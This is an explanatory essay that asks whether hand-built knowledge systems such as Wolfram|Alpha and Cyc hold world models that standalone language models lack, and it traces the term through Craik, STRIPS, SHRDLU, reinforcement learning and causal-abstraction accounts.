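# Do Hand-Built Knowledge Systems Have World Models That Language Models Lack?

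## The claim and the systems it concerns

A knowledge system is a hand-built program that parses a question, looks up data that people have selected and checked, and computes an answer. Wolfram|Alpha, which the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram launched in 2009, is the best known. Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in the 1980s, is probably the most ambitious. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that its developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. Both kinds of program take questions in plain English, but some researchers think the hand-built program contains a simple model of the world and the language model, working alone, contains none. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has argued for years that language models lack such a model.

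### One question, two routes to an answer

Weeks after ChatGPT's release, Wolfram, in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT* (January 2023), put one question to both kinds of program: how far is it from Chicago to Tokyo? ChatGPT gave a convincing answer with a wrong figure in it. Wolfram|Alpha turned the English question into a line of code, took the coordinates of the two cities from its own store, and ran an algorithm that computes the distance between them. (A reader noted in the comments that the essay shows two Wolfram figures, 6,296 and 6,313 miles. The same reader put ChatGPT's error at hundreds of miles.)

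That store is part of a knowledge base, a collection of facts, and in some systems rules, that the program consults. People curate it by choosing sources, checking entries and putting each one into a fixed format, so the software can treat one number as a latitude and another as a population. The company Wolfram advertises trillions of continuously updated data points across hundreds of subject areas.

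Cyc's knowledge base consists mostly of rules of thumb, and Lenat and Marcus (2023) describe how its staff wrote them in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. Staff members read random passages of text and looked for what the writer had left unsaid. For example, any reader of a sentence about leading a horse into a barn while its head was still wet takes the head to be the horse's. A staff member therefore notes that horses have heads and barns do not, generalises this to animals, and enters the result in a logical language as true by default. A software tool flags existing entries that seem to contradict the new one. The work took about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of assertions. Cyc gets most specific facts from outside databases, whose format its builders have matched to Cyc's own.

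A language model is trained on text rather than written entry by entry. Its developers start with a network containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* compares them to knobs that set the strength of the connections between the network's units. Wolfram (2023) writes in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that ChatGPT has 175 billion weights. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in passages of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its replies, turns the network into a usable assistant.

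After that the weights ordinarily stay fixed. The network combines a question with the weights to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, and uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Wolfram describes the numbers that represent a piece of text as the coordinates of a point in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together. A language model could therefore carry information about Tokyo in its weights, which last from one conversation to the next, or in its activations, which it computes anew for each text.

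Wolfram explained ChatGPT's wrong distance by saying that it could have reproduced the right figure if the training text had contained it, but could not get it by generalising from the distances between other cities, because the question requires an actual computation. Other questions give the network nothing to generalise from. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if it was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

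Their explanation is statistical. Initial training fits the network to the distribution of text, and no pattern in text lets it infer one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the network to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong after initial training. They say such errors persist after further training because tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

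ChatGPT's January 2023 error does not show how accurate models are in 2026. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one that reproduced both sets of coordinates correctly could work through the distance formula in text. Without tools, it would still have to get the coordinates and the formula from its weights or the prompt.

Wolfram pasted Wolfram|Alpha's result into the conversation, and ChatGPT then gave the right distance. A tool call automates this: the language model writes the request, an outside program runs it, and the software puts the output into the model's input. Wolfram's company released a plugin for ChatGPT two months after he did this by hand. In *Making Wolfram Tech Available as a Foundation Tool for LLM Systems* (February 2026), Wolfram announced a version that works with any system supporting MCP, a common standard for such connections,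 and reported that most consumer systems now support it. A claim about standalone language models, which answer without tools, therefore concerns only one component of many of the products people use. A combined system consists of a language model and the tools it can call.

### What Marcus means by a world model

The fullest source for the claim is Marcus's June 2025 essay, *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. It begins with animals. A foraging ant, for example, keeps a running record of its position as it wanders and uses that record to head straight home. Marcus defines a world model in software as a set of internal representations of particular entities in some "slice" of the world. These representations must be "persistent, stable, updatable (and ideally up-to-date)", but they need not be complete or perfectly accurate.

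Much ordinary software meets that definition. One of Marcus's examples is a database of people with their addresses and telephone numbers. Each person has a record that stays the same until somebody changes it, and queries then return the new address. Physics engines and video games track objects, their properties and their motions. A chess program stores the position of each piece and updates it after every move, as Alan Turing's design from the late 1940s did. Marcus counts the document in a word processor as part of the program's model of its world, and he says Wikipedia has "a pretty good model of the world", which its editors keep up to date.

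Much of this differs greatly from how other people use the term "world model." Mint's *AI tools are being prepared for the physical world* reports that Google, for example, applies it to Project Genie, a program that generates explorable scenes from a prompt. In a note to his essay, Marcus distinguishes his sense from the one in a DeepMind paper, where a world model is a function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. He adds that if "state" is read broadly enough, perhaps any sort of model would qualify.

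Marcus claims that language models have nothing of the kind. He says nobody can point to the place in the network that stores everything about a given person, or to the procedure that updates it when there is news. He grants that a language model may well answer a question about the population of Togo, but says it has no table of countries and populations behind the answer. It reconstructs the figure from fragments of text, which he thinks is why language models hallucinate. For example, ChatGPT called the American actor Harry Shearer British, although his Wikipedia page, which was presumably in its training data, gives his birthplace as Los Angeles.

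Chess is Marcus's main example. Opening moves follow common sequences, so a language model can reproduce them from statistics alone. By the middle of the game, the possible positions run into the billions, and the models he discusses begin to make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly stated that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then made that move in a game. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model from 2025, tried to move a pinned pawn, which would have exposed its own king.

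Marcus allows one exception, a 2023 result on the board game Othello, which he describes as the only solid case he has seen of such a network reliably keeping and using a full model of even modest complexity. In much of the essay, he complains that language models have no *explicit* models, meaning data structures that a programmer could find and edit. But his definition requires only internal representations that persist, stay stable and can be updated, and a network might in principle learn some that no programmer put there. Marcus denies that this happens, apart from Othello, but he needs more support for that than the observation that a neural network has no database inside it.

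The charge is also older than the essay. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* describes Marcus's lists of mistakes by OpenAI's early GPT models and notes that later versions quickly fixed most of them. Marcus had replied that right answers had become more likely, but that he saw no reason to think the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. If mistakes are evidence that a model of the world is missing, their disappearance should be some evidence that it is present, unless another test shows that it is still missing.

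Others think that language models acquire a world model through training. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text accurately learns a compressed and usable representation of that world.

### The argument in steps

Marcus's examples are databases and game engines. It is people who built knowledge systems who link those systems to world models. Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as an attempt to spell out the common sense and "general models of the world" that people have, and they place language models at the opposite extreme, with essentially no explicit knowledge or reasoning. Wolfram argues that any rules about which sentences make sense must rest on some model of the world, and that a computational language such as his can express one formally.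 His language has symbols for cities and molecules and can compute with them. He also admits that it has gaps. In the sentence "I bought two pounds of apples", it could represent the apples and their weight, but in 2023 it could not yet represent "I bought".

None of these authors sets the case out as a chain of premises. What follows is a reconstruction from their writings:

1. Persistent, stable, updatable internal representations of the entities in some slice of the world suffice for a world model of that slice.
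2. A knowledge system has such representations.
3. A standalone language model does not.

Therefore the knowledge system has something that the language model lacks. A further step extends the argument to a language model with tools:

4. A whole system has whatever model its parts hold and it uses.

Therefore a combined system, if it uses the knowledge system it can call, has a world model.

The conclusion about language models is weaker than it may sound, because Premise 1 is only that representations of this sort are enough for a world model. A language model could lack them and still have a world model in some other sense, such as a learned ability to predict what happens next. To conclude that language models have no world model at all, we would also need the premise that representations of Marcus's kind are *necessary*, which is much more contentious.

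The comparison must also cover one part of the world at a time. A chess program models only the board, and we can't infer from Wolfram|Alpha's coordinates for Tokyo whether it can follow a story. Similarly, a network that tracks an Othello board may have no stable record of where Harry Shearer was born.

The premises need different kinds of evidence. The premise that stable, updatable records suffice for a world model concerns what the term should mean, so no experiment can establish it. We can test it by asking whether the definition includes things nobody would want to call a model, such as a printed telephone directory, and what role the term plays in the theories that use it. Mitchell notes that the field has no agreed definition of the term.

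People can check whether a knowledge system has the records by reading how its builders organised the store, or by changing an entry and seeing whether the answers change. Outsiders have less evidence about Cyc because it is a closed, proprietary system, as *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) observes, and much of the detail comes from the company that makes it.

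*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) distinguishes evidence from a language model's behaviour from evidence found inside the network. Illegal chess moves are behavioural evidence. To get the internal kind, researchers train a probe, a simple function that tries to read some fact about the world, such as the contents of a square, from the network's activations. They may then alter the activations and see whether the output changes to match. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. A network might represent the board well but fail to use that representation, or it might play legal moves for a while by following many disconnected rules of thumb. Today's models appear to learn such rules, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*.

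The argument about combined systems mixes a philosophical question with an experimental one. The philosophical question is whether the contents of a part belong to the whole, which depends on what makes several components one system. Experiments can test whether the language model uses the part, which means calling the tool when it should, sending the right request, and basing its answer on the result. ChatGPT used the corrected distance to Tokyo, but only after a person had looked it up. Marcus calls web search only a partial workaround. He favours systems that join neural networks to symbolic programs, but in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) he warns that this approach is a starting point and not a panacea.

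## How a knowledge system answers a question

### From a question to an expression

Wolfram|Alpha first translates a question into Wolfram Language, the programming language in which Wolfram's company wrote the program. Wolfram (2019), in *Wolfram|Alpha at 10*, explains that for his team, "understanding" a question meant producing this translation. He gives the example of "What was the gdp of france in 1975?", which becomes:

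`Entity["Country", "France"][Dated["GDP", 1975]]`

The expression specifies an entity (a particular thing, here a country), one of its properties and a date. To compute the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, the program needs two city entities and a function for distances over the Earth's surface.

Users rarely type complete sentences. In *Making the World's Data Computable*, Wolfram (2010) demonstrated the system with inputs such as "male age 50 finland life expectancy". Traditional grammar was little help with input like this. Instead, employees called "linguistic curators" collect the words and phrases people use for things, and the program applies many simple rules to them to match the input to a computation it can already do. Most language software at the time had the opposite task of extracting whatever was in a long text. Wolfram was not sure that his task was easier.

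The word "Chicago" has to lead to one record in the knowledge base, so every entity has a standard label, which comes from a standards body in some fields and from Wolfram's staff in others. Curators also attach the names people use, so that "NYC" and "The Big Apple" both lead to New York City. They find many of these names on the web, but specialists often use shorthand that almost nobody writes down, so curators have to ask a specialist for it. Properties, such as a city's average traffic congestion time, are harder to handle than entities because people have many more ways of asking about them.

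Some names fit several entities. The program can often choose between them by checking which one has the property in question. "Apple" must mean the fruit in "apple vitamin C" and the company in "apple net income." The knowledge base also covers films, and Chicago is the name of one, but a film has no location, so a question about the distance from Chicago to Tokyo must mean the city.

This doesn't help with the 29 cities called Springfield, since they all have the same properties. To choose among them, the program combines each city's population, its distance from the user, whether it is in the user's country, and a "fame index" based on factors such as the length of its Wikipedia page. When the choice is uncertain, the results page shows the assumption at the top and lets the user change it. Wolfram, who made the program, claims that the first choice is right the vast majority of the time,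 but he gives no figure.

### From the expression to an answer

The program computes the distance from the two cities' coordinates, so nobody has to store a distance for every pair. Even 10,000 cities would make almost 50 million pairs.

The simplest way to compute the distance treats the Earth as a sphere. Chicago lies at about 41.88° north and 87.63° west, and Tokyo at about 35.68° north and 139.69° east. Going the shorter way round, their longitudes differ by 132.68°. Call the latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and the difference in longitude Δλ. The angle c between the two cities, measured at the centre of the Earth, then satisfies:

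cos c = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

The right-hand side comes to about −0.021, so c is about 91.2°, or 1.591 radians. Multiplying the angle in radians by the Earth's average radius of 3,959 miles gives about 6,300 miles. The two Wolfram figures for this distance, 6,296 and 6,313 miles, lie on either side of that. Allowing for the Earth's slight flattening, or measuring from a different point in either city, would shift the result by some miles, which may be why the two figures differ.

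The answer is in miles because the radius was in miles. Units are simple here but cause trouble elsewhere. A program can't use a stored number in a computation if it has no record of whether the number means tonnes or tonnes per year. In some datasets, −99 means that the value is missing, and a program that treated it as a measurement would produce nonsense averages. Curators therefore have to record what each number means along with the number.

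Some questions, such as what France's GDP was in 1975, need only a lookup of one stored value. But Wolfram reports that the vast majority of users want something computed from one or more stored values. For a television satellite, the knowledge base stores its orbital parameters, but most people want to know where to look for it in the sky. Computing that position from the parameters takes a physical model and the user's location.

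Finally, the program lays out a report in blocks called "pods", which hold tables, plots or maps and use the units customary where the user lives. People had to decide which plots to show and over what range, because no dataset determines this. Wolfram made hundreds of these decisions a day before the 2009 launch, and the program now applies rules based on such choices.

### Who maintains the data, and what goes wrong

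Importing a dataset takes minutes or hours, and Wolfram estimates that this is about 5 per cent of the work. The other 95 per cent goes into connecting the dataset to everything else. Staff look for primary sources and often have to ask the people who collected the data what a "lifetime" or "consumption" figure measures. They also write tests that the values must pass and compare new data with related data already in the system.

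Wolfram's team tried many times to extract facts from text automatically. In 2010, he thought a very good effort might get 80 per cent right, but nobody could tell which 20 per cent was wrong, so people had to check everything anyway. By 2019 his staff used machine learning to suggest entries and find anomalies, but he still wanted an expert involved every time. Language software has improved enormously since then, so the 80 per cent figure is a poor guide to what is possible today, but someone still has to check the output to find the errors.

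Curators also settle questions that have no factual answer, such as whether the Great Pyramid is a building or what Joan of Arc's occupation was. A list of the world's oldest buildings depends on what they decide about the pyramid. Some answers also require complete data. The program can sensibly rank the largest rivers, but not the smallest, because nobody has a full list of small rivers. Wolfram rates curation on a ten-level scale. Level 9 is enough to answer questions about any named ocean, while level 10 lets a programmer compute something about all oceans with none missing. Moving from level 9 to level 10 can take a year.

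Data changes at different rates. Weather, share prices and aircraft positions come in continuously from feeds. Government statistics change monthly or yearly, and deaths and elections require an update whenever they happen. An administrative boundary changes somewhere in the world every week. Wolfram found continuous feeds easier to manage than data that changes rarely, because someone has to plan for the rare changes. When a source publishes a new edition of a dataset that his staff have corrected, the staff have to reconcile their corrections with the new edition.

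When the program cannot interpret an input, the user gets no answer and the company records the input as a "fallthrough". Staff collect these every day and use them to decide which phrases and subjects to add.

Other failures come from missing everyday knowledge rather than vocabulary. In his September 2023 obituary essay, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram admits that Wolfram|Alpha "didn't stand a chance" with a simple word problem: if Mary has 7 marbles and 3 fall down a drain, how many does she have now? The subtraction is easy, but the program had no information from which to conclude that Mary no longer has the marbles that fell down the drain. The team later added templates for simple problems of this type.

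A program can also compute an answer that makes no physical sense. For example, Wolfram|Alpha will work out the calories in a cubic light year of ice cream. A reader of Wolfram's January 2023 essay suggested that this much ice cream would collapse into a black hole. Multiplying a volume by calories per unit of volume gives a number whether or not such an object could exist.

### Cyc: rules, contexts and inference

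Lenat built Cyc for questions like the one about the marbles. Lenat and Marcus recount that it began as a set of records with slots, much like today's knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Its staff soon found this too limited, and by the late 1980s they were writing entries, called assertions, in a logical language named CycL. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike in English, but CycL represents them differently because all Swedes have the same king but not the same mother. CycL can also express statements about other statements, such as what one government wants another to worry about.

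Each assertion belongs to a context, or microtheory, which is a set of assertions that hold under shared assumptions. Cyc can name several Jedi in the Star Wars context and answer that there are none in the real-world context, without contradiction. A context can also be a special case of several others, as Canadian professional hockey is of hockey, Canadian sports and the period after 1900. Contexts also keep assertions short, because an assertion in the 2023 context doesn't have to mention the year. In 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts, plus functions that combine them to make more.

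An inference engine, a program that derives new statements from existing ones, then does the reasoning. Lenat and Marcus illustrate it with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Is that person smiling? Nobody has entered the answer. The description of the situation contains a person, a daughter, and an event in which the daughter walks and the person sees her do it. It also states that she had never walked before. Using six common-sense rules, the argument goes roughly like this:

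1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children. So this person loves the daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what. So the person knows that the daughter walked.
3. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment, and she had never walked before. So she has accomplished something significant.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy. So the person is happy.
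5. When something makes you happy, you smile. So the person is smiling.

The engine reaches this conclusion by assuming that the person is *not* smiling, then combining statements two at a time until it derives a contradiction. Given the rules, the assumption must then be false. These steps serve as the explanation if a user asks why the person is smiling.

Even this small example has gaps in its reasoning. The second step yields knowledge that the daughter walked, but the fourth requires finding out that she accomplished something. The situation describes a walk with no earlier walk, while the rule about accomplishments mentions a first step. People don't notice these gaps, but a logic engine needs matching symbols or extra rules to close them.

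The rules also have exceptions, such as parents who don't smile, so the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Cyc collects arguments for and against each possible answer and applies further rules to choose between them. Suppose most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home, but most people in Vitoria mainly speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard living in Vitoria, there is an argument for each language, and Cyc chooses Basque because the rule about Vitoria is more specific.

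Lenat and Marcus warn that long chains of such rules can go wrong. If each step in a 100-step argument held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all the steps would hold only about 37 per cent of the time. In practice, many steps are true by definition, such as that a daughter is a child, and these don't fail, but the length of an argument is still not evidence of its quality.

Inference lets a few general rules replace a vast number of entries. Cyc's staff would have needed around a hundred million separate rules to record that each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing is different from the others, for example that a moose isn't a mouse. Instead they imported the biological classification and added one rule: assume that two groups share no members unless one is a subgroup of the other. Lenat and Marcus claim that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's existing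 assertions could produce tens of billions of new conclusions.

### The case for curated knowledge and its cost

Lenat and Marcus argue for writing this knowledge by hand because people leave the most basic facts out of what they write. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe will find pages on related matters but none on that question, because everyone takes the answer for granted. Lenat and Marcus also think a trustworthy system should show each step behind an answer, name the source of each fact, and withdraw a conclusion when new information overturns it. Cyc records its steps and sources, whereas the language models of 2023 could not reliably explain how they had arrived at an answer.

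The argument from unwritten knowledge has become less convincing. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate many of the statements that Cyc's staff entered by hand, using patterns they learned from text. If so, text contains much more common sense than a search for explicit sentences would suggest. The argument from traceable sources is stronger, because a model can produce a correct statement without showing where it came from. However, Lenat ran the company that sells Cyc, and he and his coauthor support their claims with examples rather than a benchmark that outsiders could repeat.

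The main technical difficulty is that the more a logical language can express, the longer a general reasoning procedure takes. Most builders of symbolic systems therefore choose a simpler language. A knowledge graph is fast, for example, but it can't represent a sentence about what one government wants another to worry about. Lenat refused to limit what his system's language could express.

His team solved this by storing the same knowledge in more than one form. Each assertion exists in CycL, and many also exist in formats that suit a particular fast procedure. One procedure handles relations that pass along a chain. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general engine would have to go from the city to the state, the country, the planet and so on. Cyc works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so the question takes one lookup. Other procedures solve quadratic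 equations or balance chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these procedures in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It applies the most efficient one that can make progress on a problem, and repeats this until it has an answer or runs out of time.

Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but Lenat reports in a footnote that his team had switched it off about ten years earlier because it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The only effect anyone noticed was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster. Cyc can therefore fail to find a conclusion that follows from its assertions if none of its special procedures leads to it.

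Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that Cyc handles English less well than the chatbots of 2023, and that it is often too slow for conversation.

### Wolfram's objection to logic

Wolfram thinks Lenat chose too narrow a framework, because logic is one formal system among many and most of what science has learned about the world takes the form of equations and algorithms. A logical system can record that Mars is a planet in the Solar System, while Wolfram's system has an algorithm to compute how Mars moves. To predict what a machine will do, Cyc would have to reason that pushing one part down pulls another up, which then makes something roll, whereas Wolfram would describe the machine with equations and solve them. He once told Lenat that Cyc reasoned as people had to in the Middle Ages, and that Wolfram|Alpha had "cheated" by using modern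 science.

The objection is convincing for planets and machines, but it describes later versions of Cyc less well, because a procedure that solves quadratic equations or balances chemical equations doesn't work by manipulating logical statements either. Lenat's team also added special algorithms for cases where pure logic was too slow. Wolfram never got to try the system. Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, once explaining that he worried Wolfram would think it was bogus.

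Wolfram|Alpha also failed the marbles problem despite having all the mathematics it needed, so a lack of algorithms isn't the only possible gap. Wolfram saw the problem as the obvious place to combine the two systems, with Cyc supplying the common sense, and he reminded Lenat of it many times. They never tried it, so nobody knows whether Cyc could have handled the problem.

### Both systems today

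Wolfram|Alpha still runs on the same principles. Its website presents Wolfram Language as the framework for all the stored knowledge and every operation on it. In 2026, Wolfram advertises data with unambiguous meanings and checks for consistent units. These are the company's own claims, with no published error rates to support them.

Cycorp, the company Lenat founded, still sells Cyc for running hospitals and supply chains, and as a layer of shared knowledge for large firms. The company advertises more than 1,100 inference engines, about the number Lenat and Marcus gave in 2023, and arguments that run to hundreds or thousands of steps.

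In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, Tudor and colleagues describe the reception of Cyc outside the company as lukewarm. They point out that running Cyc's many reasoners takes computing power, and that choosing between them takes more. They propose an open-source alternative, s(CASP), which relies on a small number of general mechanisms, produces a justification for each answer, and can handle rules with exceptions.

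In *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu concludes that the project has failed after 40 years, about 30 million rules and $200 million, and that the company's secrecy has made matters worse. Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by reading and running its own experiments once people had entered enough knowledge. According to a passage quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), this never happened.

Liu judges Cyc by its original goal of general intelligence. A system can miss that goal and still hold millions of usable rules about horses, barns and families, so Liu's verdict doesn't settle what Cyc can represent, and outsiders still can't check. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) calls for a new, open attempt, with shared conventions that would let many contributors publish modules of knowledge for others to use.

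### What the two designs share

Both systems have explicit, labeled entities and explicit relations between them, such as "daughter of" or "capital of". Both also have procedures that work on any entity of the right kind. If a curator corrects the coordinates of Tokyo, every distance from Tokyo changes automatically. If Cyc's staff withdrew the rule that people love their children, the argument that the parent is smiling would lose its first step. Cyc would also have to recompute any conclusions it had already stored using that rule. Whether these structures should be called models is a separate question, but it is clear where they are and who can change them.

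The systems differ most in what people put into them. Wolfram|Alpha contains mainly quantities and scientific methods, and is designed to give the best available value. Cyc contains mainly rules of thumb, and it weighs arguments that may conflict. They also handle change over time differently. Wolfram|Alpha can attach a date to a property, such as France's GDP in 1975, and can compute the position of something like a planet at a given time. Cyc's staff put statements that were true in different years into different contexts, and its rules estimate how likely a fact is to have lasted. For example, someone who owns a house today probably owned it last year, unless something like a divorce has intervened.

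## What counts as a world model

Wolfram|Alpha and Cyc contain entities, relations and procedures, but whether these amount to a world model depends on the definition. Marcus requires only persistent, stable, updatable representations of entities. Other researchers also expect a model to predict events or represent their causes, and some use the term only for something a program has learned.

### Trying things out in the head

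The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head. According to Quanta Magazine, he thought the organism could use the model to try out several courses of action and choose the best one before acting. For example, people know what a moving train would do to them without having to test it.

Craik's model has to run in parallel with events. A list of facts would not be enough, because nothing in it runs ahead of what happens. He did not care what the model was made of. He considered the power to model external events fundamental to both "neural machinery" and "calculating machines", so an electronic device could have a model in his sense.

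Neuroscientists later found cells in rats' brains that seem to do part of this job. Each is active when the rat is in a particular place, so a researcher can tell where the rat is from which cells are active. Li and colleagues point out that such cases and Craik's idea both involve a function from neural activity to some aspect of the real world. Having such a function is a weaker requirement than Craik's, because reading the rat's present location from its brain does not show that the rat compares routes before it sets off.

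In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved a theorem about regulators, devices that keep some part of the world in a desired condition. They took it to show that the simplest good regulator must be an isomorphic model of what it regulates, one whose states match the system's states one to one. If this held generally, competent behaviour would be proof of a model. Li and colleagues find the idea inspiring but say the theorem depends on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

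### World models written by hand

Early AI researchers used the term for something much more concrete. STRIPS was a program that planned the actions of a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, define a world model as a set of formulas in first-order logic, a formal language that can express statements about particular objects and about all objects of a kind. Suppose the robot stands at location a, while box B is at b and box C is at c. The model then contains these formulas:

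```
ATR(a)
AT(B, b)
AT(C, c)
```

ATR gives the robot's location and AT gives an object's. The model can also contain general rules, such as the rule that an object in one place is not in a different place:

∀u ∀x ∀y: (AT(u, x) and x ≠ y) → not AT(u, y)

A theorem-proving program can conclude from this rule and the second formula that box B is not at location a, although nobody entered that fact.

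The robot's possible actions are called operators. Each has a precondition, which must follow from the model before the program can apply the operator, a list of formulas to delete and a list to add. For pushing an object k from m to n, Fikes and Nilsson give:

- Precondition: ATR(m) and AT(k, m)
- Delete: ATR(m), AT(k, m)
- Add: ATR(n), AT(k, n)

Suppose the task is to bring both boxes to location a. STRIPS first tries to prove from the present model that they are already there. The proof fails, and the program looks for operators that would let it continue, such as pushing box B to a. The robot has to be at b to do that, so getting to b becomes a subgoal. The program can work out a plan in this way, and the model changes at each step:

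| Operator | Robot | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | c |
| go from a to b | b | b | c |
| push B from b to a | a | a | c |
| go from a to c | c | a | c |
| push C from c to a | a | a | a |

The robot does not move while STRIPS is planning. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an operator, which changes only the formulas in the model, from the routine that makes the robot act. STRIPS therefore tries out actions in a model and carries out only those that work there, as Craik described.

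When the robot pushes box B, box C stays at c, and a program needs some way to work this out. For an earlier planner by Cordell Green, people had to write rules for everything an action left unchanged, such as a box staying where it is when the robot moves. The program might then have to prove after every step that the box was still there. This is part of what AI researchers call the frame problem. In *STRIPS*, an earlier technical note on the robot's planning program, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) chose to list only what an action changes and assume that everything else stays the same.

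That assumption causes trouble with facts that depend on other facts. If two boxes stand side by side, the program may derive that they are next to each other and store this as a formula. When the robot pushes one box away, the formula is no longer true, but it may not be on the delete list. STRIPS therefore records which basic formulas each derived formula depends on, and checks that those basic formulas are still in the model before using the derived one. Cyc also needs to track what its stored conclusions depend on, because someone may withdraw a rule that supported them.

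Fikes and Nilsson use "world model" to mean a description of the world at one moment, and they treat planning as a search through a space of such models. Most later writers would call each description a state and would also count the operators as part of the model.

SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd from the same period, simulated a robot and a small world of blocks, boxes and pyramids on a table. Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* describes how it answers questions, carries out commands and accepts new information in ordinary English. Poplog's *Knowledge of the MSBLOCKS World* describes a similar program, in which a database lists what is currently true in the simulated world, including facts that never change, such as the colours and sizes of the boxes.

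A system with such a model can contain the information needed for an answer and still fail to give it, as a conversation on the web page *SHRDLU the Robot* shows. The user asked whether a block can support a pyramid, and SHRDLU answered yes. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it answered that it didn't know. The user then told it to stack up two pyramids, and it tried, failed and reported that it couldn't. Something in the program ruled out the stack, but the program had not used it to answer the question.

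SHRDLU impressed people, but according to Quanta Magazine, builders could not extend such handmade models to more realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them. He thought a robot did better by looking at the world than by consulting a description of it, and wrote that "the world is its own best model". His objection concerns whether handmade models are useful for robots, not whether they count as models.

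### Predicting the next state

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers in this field generally use "world model" for a transition model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. If s is the present state, a the action and s′ a possible next state, the model gives the probability

p(s′ | s, a)

The push operator in STRIPS is a special case in which one next state has probability 1. A more realistic model might give a push a 90 per cent chance of moving the box and a 10 per cent chance of leaving it where it was. If the pushes are independent, a plan with two of them has an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of working at the first attempt. A program can compare this probability with that of another plan before the robot moves.

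Opinions differ on whether the model has to be learned. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives the field's definition as a machine-learning system, typically a neural network, that computes a representation for predicting the next state. Li and colleagues describe a broader usage, in which designers sometimes supply the model, as in a program that learned chess and shogi by playing against itself, and sometimes have a separate module learn it. In both cases the designers decide where the model is, so the program clearly has one.

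Other reinforcement-learning programs have no such module and learn directly which action to take. Some still appear to develop internal maps. Li and colleagues mention navigation agents in which researchers reported finding map-like representations that nobody had built in. These agents are much closer to language models, whose designers didn't specify a world model either.

A transition model doesn't have to represent any entities. If each state is a video frame, a network could predict the next frame well without separately representing any object in the picture. Li and colleagues therefore warn that a network that researchers call a world model may not contain one in their sense.

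Companies use the term in a similar way. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) divides the products now called world models into renderers, simulators and planners. It describes world models as learning the statistical structure of space and time, and language models as learning the statistical structure of text. A language model isn't a world model in this sense, but it could still have learned a model of the world from text.

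### Preserving causes

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul require more of a world model than prediction. They define world models as causal abstractions that preserve the structure of real-world entities and processes. Their examples of what these models represent include objects with shapes and physical properties, scenes that one can move through, and agents with beliefs and desires.

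The technical term for preserving structure is homomorphism. Take the problem of Mary's seven marbles, three of which fall down a drain. Let h be the function that counts the marbles she has, w her situation before the accident, F the accident itself, and G the operation of subtracting three. The count preserves the structure of what happened if

h(F(w)) = G(h(w))

The left-hand side means letting the marbles fall and then counting what is left, which gives 4. The right-hand side means counting first and then subtracting, which gives 7 − 3 = 4. The count is an abstraction because it leaves out the marbles' colours and positions, but it changes as the situation changes.

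Yildirim and Paul call these representations causal because they capture real processes in an abstract and efficient form. A physics engine, for example, represents how objects move and collide. A record that ice cream sales and drownings rise together might allow good predictions, but it does not represent the summer heat that causes both.

Yildirim and Paul use this definition to separate two kinds of knowledge. A system has *instrumental* knowledge if it can give true and relevant answers across a wide range of tasks. It has *worldly* knowledge of a statement only if it uses a world model to grasp what the statement is about. For example, most people know that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. According to Yildirim and Paul, people know this by using a model of how objects move and react to forces.

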